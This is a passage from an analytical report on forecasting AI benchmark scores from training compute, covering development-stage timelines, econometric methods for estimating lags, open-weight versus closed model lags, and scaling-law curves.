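|---|---|---|
| Ordering and receiving chips | 6–12 | Epoch AI; SuperDataScience |
| Building a data centre | 12–24 | Epoch AI |
| Installing the chips | 0–3 | upper end from Epoch AI's assumption of one quarter |
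| Next-token training | 4–9 | Epoch AI's trend and limit |
| Post-training, testing and release | 2–6 | upper end from GPT-6.2 Astra; lower end assumed |
| Independent evaluation | 0–2 | assumed |

The total depends on the starting point.

| Count begins at | Every stage at its shortest | Middle | Every stage at its longest | Range if stages vary independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to build a data centre | 18 months | 31 | 44 | 24–38 |
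| Order of chips for an existing building | 12 months | 22 | 32 | 17–27 |
| Start of the main training run | 6 months | 11.5 | 17 | 8–15 |

The ranges in the last column are narrower than the stage ranges added together because long and short stages partly cancel out. From the start of training, for example, the three stages can differ from their middle values by 2.5, 2 and 1 months. The square root of the sum of their squares is 3.4, which gives a total of 11.5 ± 3.4 months. This calculation assumes the stages are independent, but a very large project is likely to have both a longer construction period and a longer training run, so the true range is probably somewhat wider.

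A deliberate delay like the one for Mythos would add up to four months to any of these totals. Very large sites can take longer than 24 months to build, but a few projects are much faster. xAI built Colossus in 122 days. Dates in the forum post *Slowdown After 2028* suggest that xAI had trained Grok 3 on it by the end of 2024, and the company released the model in February 2025. The whole process seems to have taken less than a year, well below the 18 months in the table.

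The shortest stages, installation and evaluation, should also be the most stable. Training time has grown with scale but should level off around 2027 if the argument about the longest worthwhile run is right. Construction time depends on scale and power supply, and the wait for chips depends on how many other buyers are in the queue. The time from the end of training to release used to depend mainly on how much work remained. Since 2026 it has also depended on what developers consider safe, and it may soon depend on regulators too.

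The delay measured from the start of training has the narrowest range, but developers seldom announce when a run begins. Construction is much easier to observe and gives earlier warning, but the delay measured from it has a range more than a year wide.

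## Measuring the lag

The stages add up to 8 to 15 months from the start of a training run to a published score. An analyst could try to narrow this range by measuring how far the score series lags the compute series. This is hard because two series that both grow steadily contain almost no information about the delay between them.

### Why steady growth hides the lag

Suppose the logarithm of compute grows in a straight line, so that log C(t) = a + gt. Compute L years earlier was then

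**log C(t − L) = a + gt − gL**

The lag lowers the line by gL and leaves its slope unchanged. If each unit of log compute adds k points to the score, starting from a constant b, the score is

**S(t) = b + k log C(t − L) = (b + ka − kgL) + kgt**

The data determine the slope, kg, and the total inside the brackets. But b and L appear only inside the brackets, so a higher b can offset a longer lag and leave the line unchanged. All values of L therefore fit equally well, and more years of steady growth don't help distinguish them.

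If compute grows fivefold a year, its log₁₀ rises by 0.70 a year. If all of the ECI's 14 points a year came from compute, k would be 20 points per tenfold increase. The values of b for lags of 6 and 18 months would then differ by 14 points, and both lags would fit every past score equally well. Their forecasts would differ only once compute growth changed. If compute growth slowed in January 2027, score growth would slow in July 2027 with the 6-month lag and in July 2028 with the 18-month lag.

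An analyst could estimate b from pairs of compute and score for the same model, but only if training methods don't change. Suppose compute adds 7 points a year and better methods add another 7. A curve fitted to models from a year ago is now 7 points too low, and the analyst has to assume another year of compute growth to make up the difference. The analyst would therefore estimate a true lag of 12 months as zero.

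Bends and bumps in compute can reveal the lag even if b is unknown. If compute growth drops in January and score growth drops in October, the lag is nine months. But frontier training compute has had few clear bends since 2020, and the ECI's acceleration in April 2024 probably came from new training methods.

### Crossing times

The most direct way to measure the lag between two series is to pick a level, find the date each series first reached it, and subtract one date from the other. The lag is the average of these differences over many levels.

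This method works best when both series use the same unit, as when one group of models follows another on the same benchmark. For compute and scores, the analyst also needs f to match amounts of compute to scores. It assumes that the lag is about the same at every level and that a record reflects ability more than luck.

Leaving out unfinished crossings makes the lag look too short, because long waits are the most likely to be unfinished. Suppose the follower took three months to reach each of two levels and still hasn't reached a third after twelve months. The average of the finished crossings is three months, but the average of all three waits is already six months and will keep rising until the follower reaches the third level.

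### Spurious regression

Two series that both trend upwards correlate highly at almost any shift, and can do so even when they are unrelated. Choosing the shift with the highest correlation is therefore an unreliable way to measure the lag between them.

Yule (1926), in *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, found a correlation of 0.95 between the death rate in England and Wales and the share of marriages held in the Church of England, both of which fell between 1866 and 1911. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, reproduced the problem by simulating pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step, and regressing one on the other. The usual significance test indicated a relation in about three-quarters of the pairs, when the expected rate was about 5%.

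The test is unreliable because it treats each observation as independent. In a trending series, each quarter's value is mostly carried over from the previous quarter, so twenty quarters provide far fewer than twenty independent observations. A high correlation between the levels of compute and scores is therefore weak evidence that the two are related, and even weaker evidence of a particular lag.

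### Correlating growth rates

The usual remedy is to correlate growth rates instead of levels. The analyst calculates the change in log compute and the change in the score for each quarter, shifts the compute changes by zero, one, two or more quarters, and calculates the correlation at each shift. The shift with the highest correlation is the estimated lag. This method assumes a single, constant lag and a fixed number of points for each unit of log compute.

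In the invented example below, each quarter's score growth, in points, is 20 times the growth in log₁₀ compute two quarters earlier. Log growth of 0.10 means that compute rises by 26% in the quarter, and 0.30 means that it doubles. The last column adds errors of up to two points to the score growth.

| Quarter | Growth in log₁₀ compute | Score growth | Score growth with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | – | – |
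| 2 | 0.10 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.30 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | – | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | – | 2 | 2 |

Without noise, the lag is visible by eye. Compute growth jumps in quarter 3 and score growth jumps in quarter 5. The correlations at each lag, using every quarter with both figures, are as follows.

| Lag in quarters | Levels, no noise | Growth rates, no noise | Growth rates, with noise |
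|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | −0.65 | −0.32 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.22 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.96 | −0.65 | −0.27 |

The levels correlate at 0.96 or more at every lag, even though only one lag is right. The correlation between growth rates is clearly highest at two quarters before the noise is added, but afterward it is nearly the same at two and three quarters. With only eight pairs of observations, the 95% interval for the correlation at two quarters runs from −0.07 to 0.93, so the analyst can't rule out a correlation of zero.

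Noise can lead an analyst to pick the wrong lag even when the task is easier than any real one. Suppose the analyst knows that the multiplier is 20 and that the lag is one, two or three quarters, and picks the lag whose predictions for quarters 4 to 9 have the smallest squared errors. If the noise is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the analyst picks the wrong lag about 0.5% of the time. This rises to about 15% at 2 points and about 30% at 3 points.

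Noise of around 2 points is realistic. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for o1 and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro correspond to standard errors of about 0.9 and 1.4 points. If those errors were independent, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of 1.7 points.

How unevenly compute grows matters as much as the noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the chance of preferring a given wrong lag to the right one is Φ(−d / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and d is the distance between the two lags' predictions (the square root of the sum of their squared differences). In the example, d is 5.8 between lags of one and two quarters, and 5.5 between lags of two and three. If compute had grown by the same amount every quarter, d would be zero and the analyst could only guess which lag was right.

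### Distributed lags

Because some compute goes into experiments, an increase may affect scores over several quarters. A distributed-lag regression estimates the effect at each delay separately:

**ΔS(t) = α + β₀Δc(t) + β₁Δc(t − 1) + … + β₄Δc(t − 4) + error**

Here c is log compute and Δ means the change over one quarter. If β₁ is 5, β₂ is 10, β₃ is 5 and the others are zero, a tenfold increase in compute eventually adds 20 points, with an average lag of two quarters. The regression assumes that these effects stay the same over time and that nothing else that affects scores changes along with compute.

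It also needs a lot of data. The equation above has six unknowns, but the example has only four quarters, 5 to 8, for which every term is available. Almon (1965) dealt with this problem in *The Distributed Lag Between Capital Appropriations and Expenditures*, a study of how long American manufacturers took to spend money set aside for investment. She assumed that the effects followed a smooth curve. A quadratic curve takes three numbers to describe, however many lags it covers. With the constant α, there are still four unknowns for four quarters, which leaves no data to check the fit.

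Even with longer series, the estimates can be unreliable. If compute growth barely changes from one quarter to the next, Δc(t − 1) and Δc(t − 2) are nearly equal, and the regression can't reliably separate their effects. The estimated total effect may be fairly accurate while the estimated individual effects swing between large positive and negative values. A forecaster mainly needs the individual effects, since they determine the timing.

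### Cointegration and error correction

Correlating growth rates avoids spurious results but discards the long-run relation between the levels. *Co-integration and Error Correction* (Engle and Granger, 1987) sets out a way to use both growth rates and levels. Two series are cointegrated if each wanders without returning to a fixed value but some combination of them does return. The standard illustration is a person walking a dog on a lead. Either could end up anywhere, but the lead stops them from ending up far apart.

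The analyst first regresses the score on log compute, S(t) = α + βc(t) + u(t), and tests whether the gap u tends to close again. If it doesn't, the relation may be spurious and the analyst should stop. If it does, the next regression estimates how quickly it closes:

**ΔS(t) = −λu(t − 1) + γΔc(t − 1) + error**

The coefficient λ is the share of the gap between scores and their long-run level that closes each quarter. Suppose λ is 0.25, γ is zero, and a jump in compute leaves scores 8 points below that level. Scores then rise by 2 points in the first quarter, 1.5 in the second and 1.1 in the third. Half the gap closes in about seven months.

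Error correction doesn't suit training runs very well, because its effect is largest at the start, whereas a new cluster adds nothing to scores for months and then a good deal at once. The method also assumes a stable long-run relation between compute and scores, but better training methods keep raising the score that a given amount of compute can reach. Adding a time trend to the first regression would allow for this, but log compute is itself close to a time trend, so the regression can't separate the two.

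### Granger causality

Even a well-estimated lag doesn't prove that compute raises scores. *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (Granger, 1969) proposed a test based on prediction. The analyst forecasts the score from its own past values, then adds past values of compute and checks whether the errors get significantly smaller. If they do, compute "Granger-causes" the score.

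The name "Granger causality" is misleading because the test only detects whether one series helps predict another. Sales of Christmas cards help predict Christmas, but they don't cause it. In AI, a large round of funding could pay for chips in one quarter and for researchers whose ideas raise scores three quarters later. Compute would then Granger-cause scores even if the extra chips sat idle. Causation could also run the other way, if developers buy chips because their unreleased models are already doing well.

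If compute predicts later scores, that is enough for forecasting as long as the forces behind both stay the same. A power shortage would change those forces. If funding had been driving both compute and scores, the shortage would slow compute without slowing scores as much as past data implied. Forecasting scores in that situation requires a causal relation between the two, which timing alone can't establish.

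### Lags between groups of models

The best-measured lags in AI are between groups of models. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail closed ones, and Chinese models trail American ones. These comparisons avoid much of the difficulty described above because both groups are scored on the same scale, so the analyst can directly compare when each group reached a given score.

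Epoch AI has published most of the estimates. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag separately for cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software faults, and published its results in July 2026 in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Follower and leader | Period | Average or current lag | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
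| Open-weight behind closed | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (3 in the headline) | 1.1 to 5.3 months (90% interval) |
| Open-weight behind closed | January to May 2026 | 4 months | 6 months under a stricter rule |
| Chinese behind US | since 2023 | 7 months | 4 to 14 months (lowest and highest) |
| Open-weight behind closed, cyber (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | 4 on narrow tasks, almost 7 on long attacks |
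| Open-weight behind closed, cyber (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | – |

For the October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI plotted the best open and closed ECI scores over time and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines. It counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. By this standard, DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, scoring 125 to GPT-4's 126. The interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months is for the average lag, and individual lags vary much more. Llama 3.1-405B, for example, was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

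In 2026, Epoch AI made the comparison day by day. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it drew random samples from the benchmark scores, allowing repeats, and refitted the ECI to each sample. An open model counted as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous because a model that is probably worse can still pass. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew from four months to six.

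The difference in scores supports the longer figure. Open models were 8 ECI points behind on average, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that gap equals a lag of about seven months.

The measured lag depends heavily on the rule used to calculate it. The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 151.6. The closed frontier had passed that score about five months earlier, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025.

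| Question | Closed release that starts the clock | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| How long did open models take to reach GPT-5's score of 150? | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| How long ago did closed models pass Kimi K2.6's score? | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| What if a difference of up to 2.6 points counts as a tie? | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 2.4 months |

All three definitions of the lag are reasonable, but the longest lag they give is more than three times the shortest. Frontier scores rise in steps, so a small change in the level or the tolerance can move the crossing to a release months earlier or later.

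Epoch AI also calculated the Chinese lag day by day, but treated scores within one ECI point as equal. The maximum of 14 months comes from GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is largely the lag between open and closed models measured differently. The average is longer partly because a one-point tolerance is stricter, and partly because American open models such as Llama 3.1-405B count towards the open frontier but not the Chinese one.

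Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, scores about where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The scores are on the Cyber ECI, which Epoch AI built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks using a modified version of the usual index. Most of these benchmarks test how well a model can build an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a known weakness.

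AISI matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results and counted the time between their releases. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. A model might also stall because it can't sustain a long plan, even if its cyber skills are good enough.

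Lyptus Research separately estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 5.7 months on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder. In the same study, the time horizon of AI models doubled about every 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as closed ones. Changing the test conditions could easily shift results by more than this lag. Raising the token limit from two million to ten million lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5, equivalent to about ten months of progress.

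### How stable these lags are

Private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, tend to give longer lags than public ones. Epoch AI thinks developers of open models probably tune them more aggressively to public tests, and says its four-month estimate may therefore be too short.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a private benchmark. DeepSeek-R1, the first capable open reasoning model, came out four months after o1-preview but didn't match its score, and no open model had done so eleven months after o1-preview's release. Epoch AI's average lag of 3.5 months covers the same period. WeirdML had only 19 tasks at the time, so its lags are imprecise, but a lag of at least eleven months is hard to reconcile with a stable lag of three or four.

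The lag also depends on the subject of the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a benchmark of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. An analyst can't avoid these differences by using the same tests throughout. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call using the same tests a mistake because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once the leading models reach the ceiling of an old test, the followers close the gap on that test whether or not they are catching up in general.

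The measured lag misses part of the gap because Epoch AI can only score models with enough public results, which excludes unreleased ones. Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos overlapped with most of the period used for the four-month estimate. If the laboratories' best closed models were several months ahead of the best ones they had released, the real lag was longer by about that much.

It isn't clear whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, but the newer figure is well inside the older estimate's interval and comes from a different procedure. On cyber tasks, AISI found that the lag had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026. AISI warned that the narrowing didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

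Those jumps show a weakness in any lag measured backwards from the follower's current score. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend on the Cyber ECI. An open model that keeps improving on trend would need about seven extra months to match it, but the measured lag won't include those months until they have passed.

On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, while Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). Kimi may have matched a frontier score from three months earlier, but nobody knows how long open models will take to reach 65.

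### Why they don't measure the lag from compute

None of these figures can replace L in S(t) = f(C(t − L)). Suppose the leader has enough compute for a certain score at time T₁ and reaches that score after a lag L₁. The follower has what it needs at T₂ and reaches the score after L₂. The lag between the groups is

**(T₂ − T₁) + (L₂ − L₁)**

If L₁ and L₂ are equal, they cancel, so an open-weight lag of four months is compatible with a compute lag of either three months or two years for both groups. If new safety rules delayed every release by six months, L would rise by six months, but the lag between the groups would stay the same.

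The follower may also need much less compute. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, has an ECI of 147.4 and an estimated training compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores slightly higher at 148.2 with only 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, but an 86-fold difference is too large for estimation error alone to explain. At fivefold growth a year, compute would take 2.8 years to increase that much, but the two releases were less than seven months apart. Better methods and learning from the leader's outputs probably explain much of how the follower caught up.

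A change in compute that affected only one group would be more informative. Something like this may be happening in China. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware described tighter American rules on renting chips in Asia to Chinese companies, and cited a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had less access to chips. The article estimated that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six.

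If Chinese compute growth drops and American growth doesn't, the time until Chinese scores fall further behind would be a rare direct measurement of the lag L. But American developers were also making it harder to train on their models' outputs at about the same time, which could slow Chinese progress with a different delay. The two effects couldn't be separated using the scores alone.

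## Converting compute into a benchmark score

A forecaster who has chosen a lag knows which month's compute to use, but still needs the curve f to convert it into a score. Some researchers fit a curve directly from compute to the score. Others first convert compute into something that changes more smoothly, such as loss or a general measure of capability, and then convert that into the score. Both kinds of curve go out of date as training methods improve, so the forecaster also needs to estimate how fast those methods are improving.

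### The direct route

The simplest direct curve is a straight line in log-odds:

**ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + s log₁₀ C**

Here p is the score after correction for guessing, C is training compute, a sets the position of the curve, and s is how many log-odds units a tenfold increase in compute adds. The line becomes an S-curve when the score is plotted as a percentage against log compute. Only a and s are unknown, so an analyst can fit the line with few models and needs to know only each model's compute and score.

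Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used another S-shaped curve with two unknowns, −ln p = A / C^α. They trained their own models at Apple, fitted the curve to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, their predictions were off by an average of about 2 percentage points.

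The two curves can agree on past data and still give different forecasts, and a few noisy scores won't show which is right. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 30% to 59% with a tenfold increase in compute. Fitted to those two points, the log-odds line predicts 83% after the next tenfold increase, while the Gompertz curve predicts 79%.

An error of 2 points is very good, but the conditions were much easier than those a forecaster faces. Krajewski and colleagues used one architecture, one mixture of data and, in this test, 20 training tokens per parameter. Their largest run used less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's estimated compute. When they trained on ordinary web text without the added code and mathematics, scores on code and mathematics benchmarks fell to about chance. Outsiders rarely know what data a frontier developer used, so they can't tell whether the old curve still applies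 to the next model.

### Going through loss

The usual two-step route, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) sets it out, begins with a power law for loss and then applies a sigmoid:

**loss = γ + αC^(−β)**

**p = sigmoid(m(ℓ₀ − loss))**

The constant γ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, ℓ₀ is the loss at which the model scores 50%, and m is the steepness of the second curve. Loss falls even while models are too weak to answer any questions, so small models should provide some information even when they all score zero. Meta used this method for Llama 3, with the model's error in predicting the correct answers as the loss.

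Loss also helps when models split their compute differently between parameters and training tokens. Llama 3-8B trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter and Llama 3.1-405B on about 39. A curve that maps compute directly to score uses only the product of parameters and tokens, whereas a scaling law for loss can include each separately.

Owen took this approach in a 2023 Epoch AI study, which later papers cite as Owen (2024). The study covers 36 model sizes in 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen estimated each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens, then fitted a sigmoid from loss to score. The scores came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks.

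To test the method, Owen hid the models with the lowest losses, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the hidden scores. When the forecast covered a tenfold increase in compute, the average error on the combined scores was 6 points, and it grew with larger increases. That is accurate enough to be useful, but the error is large compared with the roughly 12 points that a tenfold increase in compute adds on GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI's later data. All the models in the test predate the reasoning models of 2024.

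Owen warned that weak models reveal little about when a steep rise will begin. A later test in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) supports this. Its two-step forecast, which used models with scores close to zero, stayed almost flat at zero and missed the real scores by 16 to 24 points. Knowing the loss didn't help, because the weak models' results didn't yet show which loss corresponded to success.

The same paper then fitted the second curve with scores from stronger models, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. The sigmoid fitted well, but it was so steep that errors in the predicted loss still spoiled the forecast. For example, if a score rises from 20% to 80% while loss falls by 0.2, then m is about 14, and an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss moves a score of 50% by 7 points.

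Krajewski and colleagues compared the two routes on their own models. In this test, the two-step forecasts missed by an average of 4.4 points with a straight line in the second step and 4.7 with an S-curve, while their direct curve missed by 1.5. They attribute the larger misses to errors in the first step that grow in the second. *Item Response Scaling Laws* adds that the fitted S-curve can depend on the starting values given to the fitting program, so two analysts with the same data could get different curves.

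The direct route can also allow for different ratios of tokens to parameters. Krajewski and colleagues replaced A / C^α with A / N^α + B / D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The average error on models left out of the fit was 1.8 points. This result weakens the main argument for using loss, at least for models that score clearly above chance. Outsiders can rarely use loss for closed models, because developers don't publish it or the figures needed to estimate it.

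### Going through general capability

The other two-step route uses a measure built from benchmark scores instead of loss. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores for 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes from the same developer, usually trained in much the same way. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the variation between models.

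One combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. The first was close to an average of all the benchmarks. The second gave most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third to programming. Within each family, the first rose in a nearly straight line with log compute, with an R² above 0.9. This gives two equations:

**capability = θ log C + ν**

**p = sigmoid(β × capability + α)**

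θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more capability out of the same compute. β and α depend only on the benchmark, so they are the same for every family. The analyst can therefore fit the second equation to every model with scores on the benchmarks, including closed models whose training compute is not public.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2-7B and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. Capability predicted these scores much better than compute did. They published their curves in May 2024 and by September had checked them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B. The predictions held up well, which is better evidence than a test on data the researchers had already seen.

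However, these tests mostly covered the second equation. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps, from its scores on simpler benchmarks. A model that doesn't exist yet has no such scores, so the forecaster has to calculate its capability from the first equation, using the θ and ν of a family that may not exist yet either.

Later work supports the idea that a few dimensions are enough, but suggests that they can change. The ECI uses only one and still predicts most benchmarks well. Ho and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Burnham of nearly the same data, which found a second dimension, common in Claude models, that combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics. In the 2024 data, coding and mathematics went together in the second dimension. A curve that depended on this pairing would probably have become less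 accurate.

Ho and colleagues describe the link between compute and capability as

**capability = k ln C + b**

where b stands for the quality of the training methods. Substituting this into the ECI's formula for scores gives

**p = sigmoid(a(k ln C + b − D))**

where a and D are the benchmark's slope and difficulty. This is a straight line in log-odds again, with s equal to 2.3ak. The two-step route therefore has the same shape as the simple direct curve, but it can use more data. The values of a and D come from every model that took the benchmark, and only k requires models with known compute.

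### Slopes across released models

Most outsiders can only compare the models that companies have released. Epoch AI did this in early 2025 and found that each tenfold increase in compute raised scores by about 12 points on GPQA Diamond and 17 points on MATH Level 5. These slopes approximate the middle of an S-curve with a straight line, so they can't hold near the benchmark's ceiling.

The slopes also include some of the effect of better methods. Four Llama models from Epoch AI's data help separate that effect from the effect of compute.

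| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | April 2024 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 30% | 8% |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 38% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 45% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51% | 45% |

Between the two Llama 3 models, a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to a gain of about 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 13 on MATH Level 5. Between the two Llama 3.1 models, the gain is about 9 points on each benchmark. All four figures are below Epoch AI's slopes, as we would expect if better methods had raised the scores of the larger models. But this evidence is weak, because each comparison uses only two models and the GPQA scores have standard errors of 2.3 to 4 points.

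The two 70B models have the same estimated compute, but the newer one scores 17 points higher on MATH Level 5. Three months of other changes therefore raised the score as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, based on Epoch AI's slope. The slightly different settings Epoch AI used for the two models are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Reasoning models depart even further from these slopes. OpenAI released o1-preview seven weeks after Llama 3.1-405B, and it scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, compared with Llama's 51%. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gain would take 38 times as much compute, or about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is three times the estimate for Grok 4, which came out ten months after o1-preview. It is much more likely that reasoning training raised the score models reach with a given amount of compute.

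### Why averages are smoother than single tasks

Overall benchmark scores often rise steadily while scores on individual tasks jump. In Owen's backtests, the error was below 10% for more than half of the individual tasks but much larger for some others.

Whether a benchmark score rises smoothly or jumps can depend on how much its questions differ in the compute they require. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and models go from always failing a question to always answering it correctly once their training compute passes a certain threshold. If the thresholds are spread evenly on a log scale between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, the overall score rises smoothly by 50 points for each tenfold increase in compute, even though accuracy on each question jumps. If all the thresholds lie between 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the overall score jumps too. A varied collection such as BIG-Bench is closer to the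 first case, while a single task made up of similar questions can be closer to the second.

The scoring rule can also turn steady improvement in a model into a jump in its score. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right, and it gets credit only if all ten are right. Raising its chance on each step from 80% to 90% then raises its chance of getting credit from about 11% to about 35%.

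| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The chance of success on each step rises by 20 points between the first two rows, but the benchmark score barely changes. Raising that chance from 80% to 95% then adds 49 points to the score. A forecaster who saw only the weaker models' scores would miss most of the improvement.

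Multiple-choice tests introduce a different problem. A model's choice is the option it considers most probable, so the result depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 30%, it answers correctly when the other three options get 25%, 25% and 20%, but incorrectly when they get 35%, 20% and 15%, even though the loss on the correct answer is the same. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues give this as a reason the abilities of frontier models have been hard to predict from scale. It may also be why multiple-choice tasks were among the worst predicted in Owen's study.

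Researchers can avoid some of these jumps by forecasting a more gradual measure. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. It forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, which keeps changing even when the pass rate is tiny. The overall trend was smooth, although results on some problems worsened before improving as compute increased. Researchers who need the published percentage still have to convert the forecast into a pass rate.

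Researchers disagree about how many sudden jumps in benchmark scores disappear with a better measure. Krajewski and colleagues cite one study that attributes apparent jumps to scoring thresholds and another that finds real changes once loss falls below a certain level. Some jumps may appear only because too few models were tested. Ruan and colleagues re-examined four tasks where earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. With many more models, the scores followed steep but smooth S-curves. A smooth curve can still be so steep that a small error in compute or capability causes a large error in the forecast.

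### Effective compute and better methods

Better training methods shift f, and forecasters usually represent the shift as extra compute. If methods become g times more efficient each year, the effective compute of a model trained Y years after the reference date is

**effective compute = C × g^Y**

The forecaster then puts effective compute into the old curve. Published estimates of g range from about 3 to 60, largely because they measure different things.

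Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured progress in next-token training. They collected 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, along with their losses on standard collections of text. They then fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token becomes more effective every year. If T_N is the time it takes for effective parameters to double at a fixed model size, and T_D is the same for data, effective compute doubles in

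**T_C = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D)**

For example, doubling times of 12 months for parameters and 28 months for data would give 8.4 months for compute. The median estimate is also 8.4 months, or about a 2.7-fold gain a year, which forecasters usually round to 3. The 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold. These gains exclude post-training, so they are probably too low for benchmark scores today.

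In the ECI paper from December 2025, Ho and colleagues used capability instead of loss, so their estimate includes the effects of post-training. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, assuming that the models in each family shared the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. They then calculated b for the models at the capability frontier and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

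The sixfold estimate depends heavily on k, because b is the capability left after subtracting the effect of compute. A lower k means that compute explains less of the progress and better methods explain more. The Llama 2 models have a k of 0.20, which gives a gain of fourfold a year. The Llama 3.1 models have a k of 0.12, which gives twentyfold. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold, and each family has only four models. The central estimate rose to ninefold when Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models.

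A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, got much higher figures in December 2025. The analysis tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each of a set of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The required compute fell 16-fold a year at the median score and about 60-fold in a weighted average. The yearly declines for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, so a few unusual models could have a large effect on the results.

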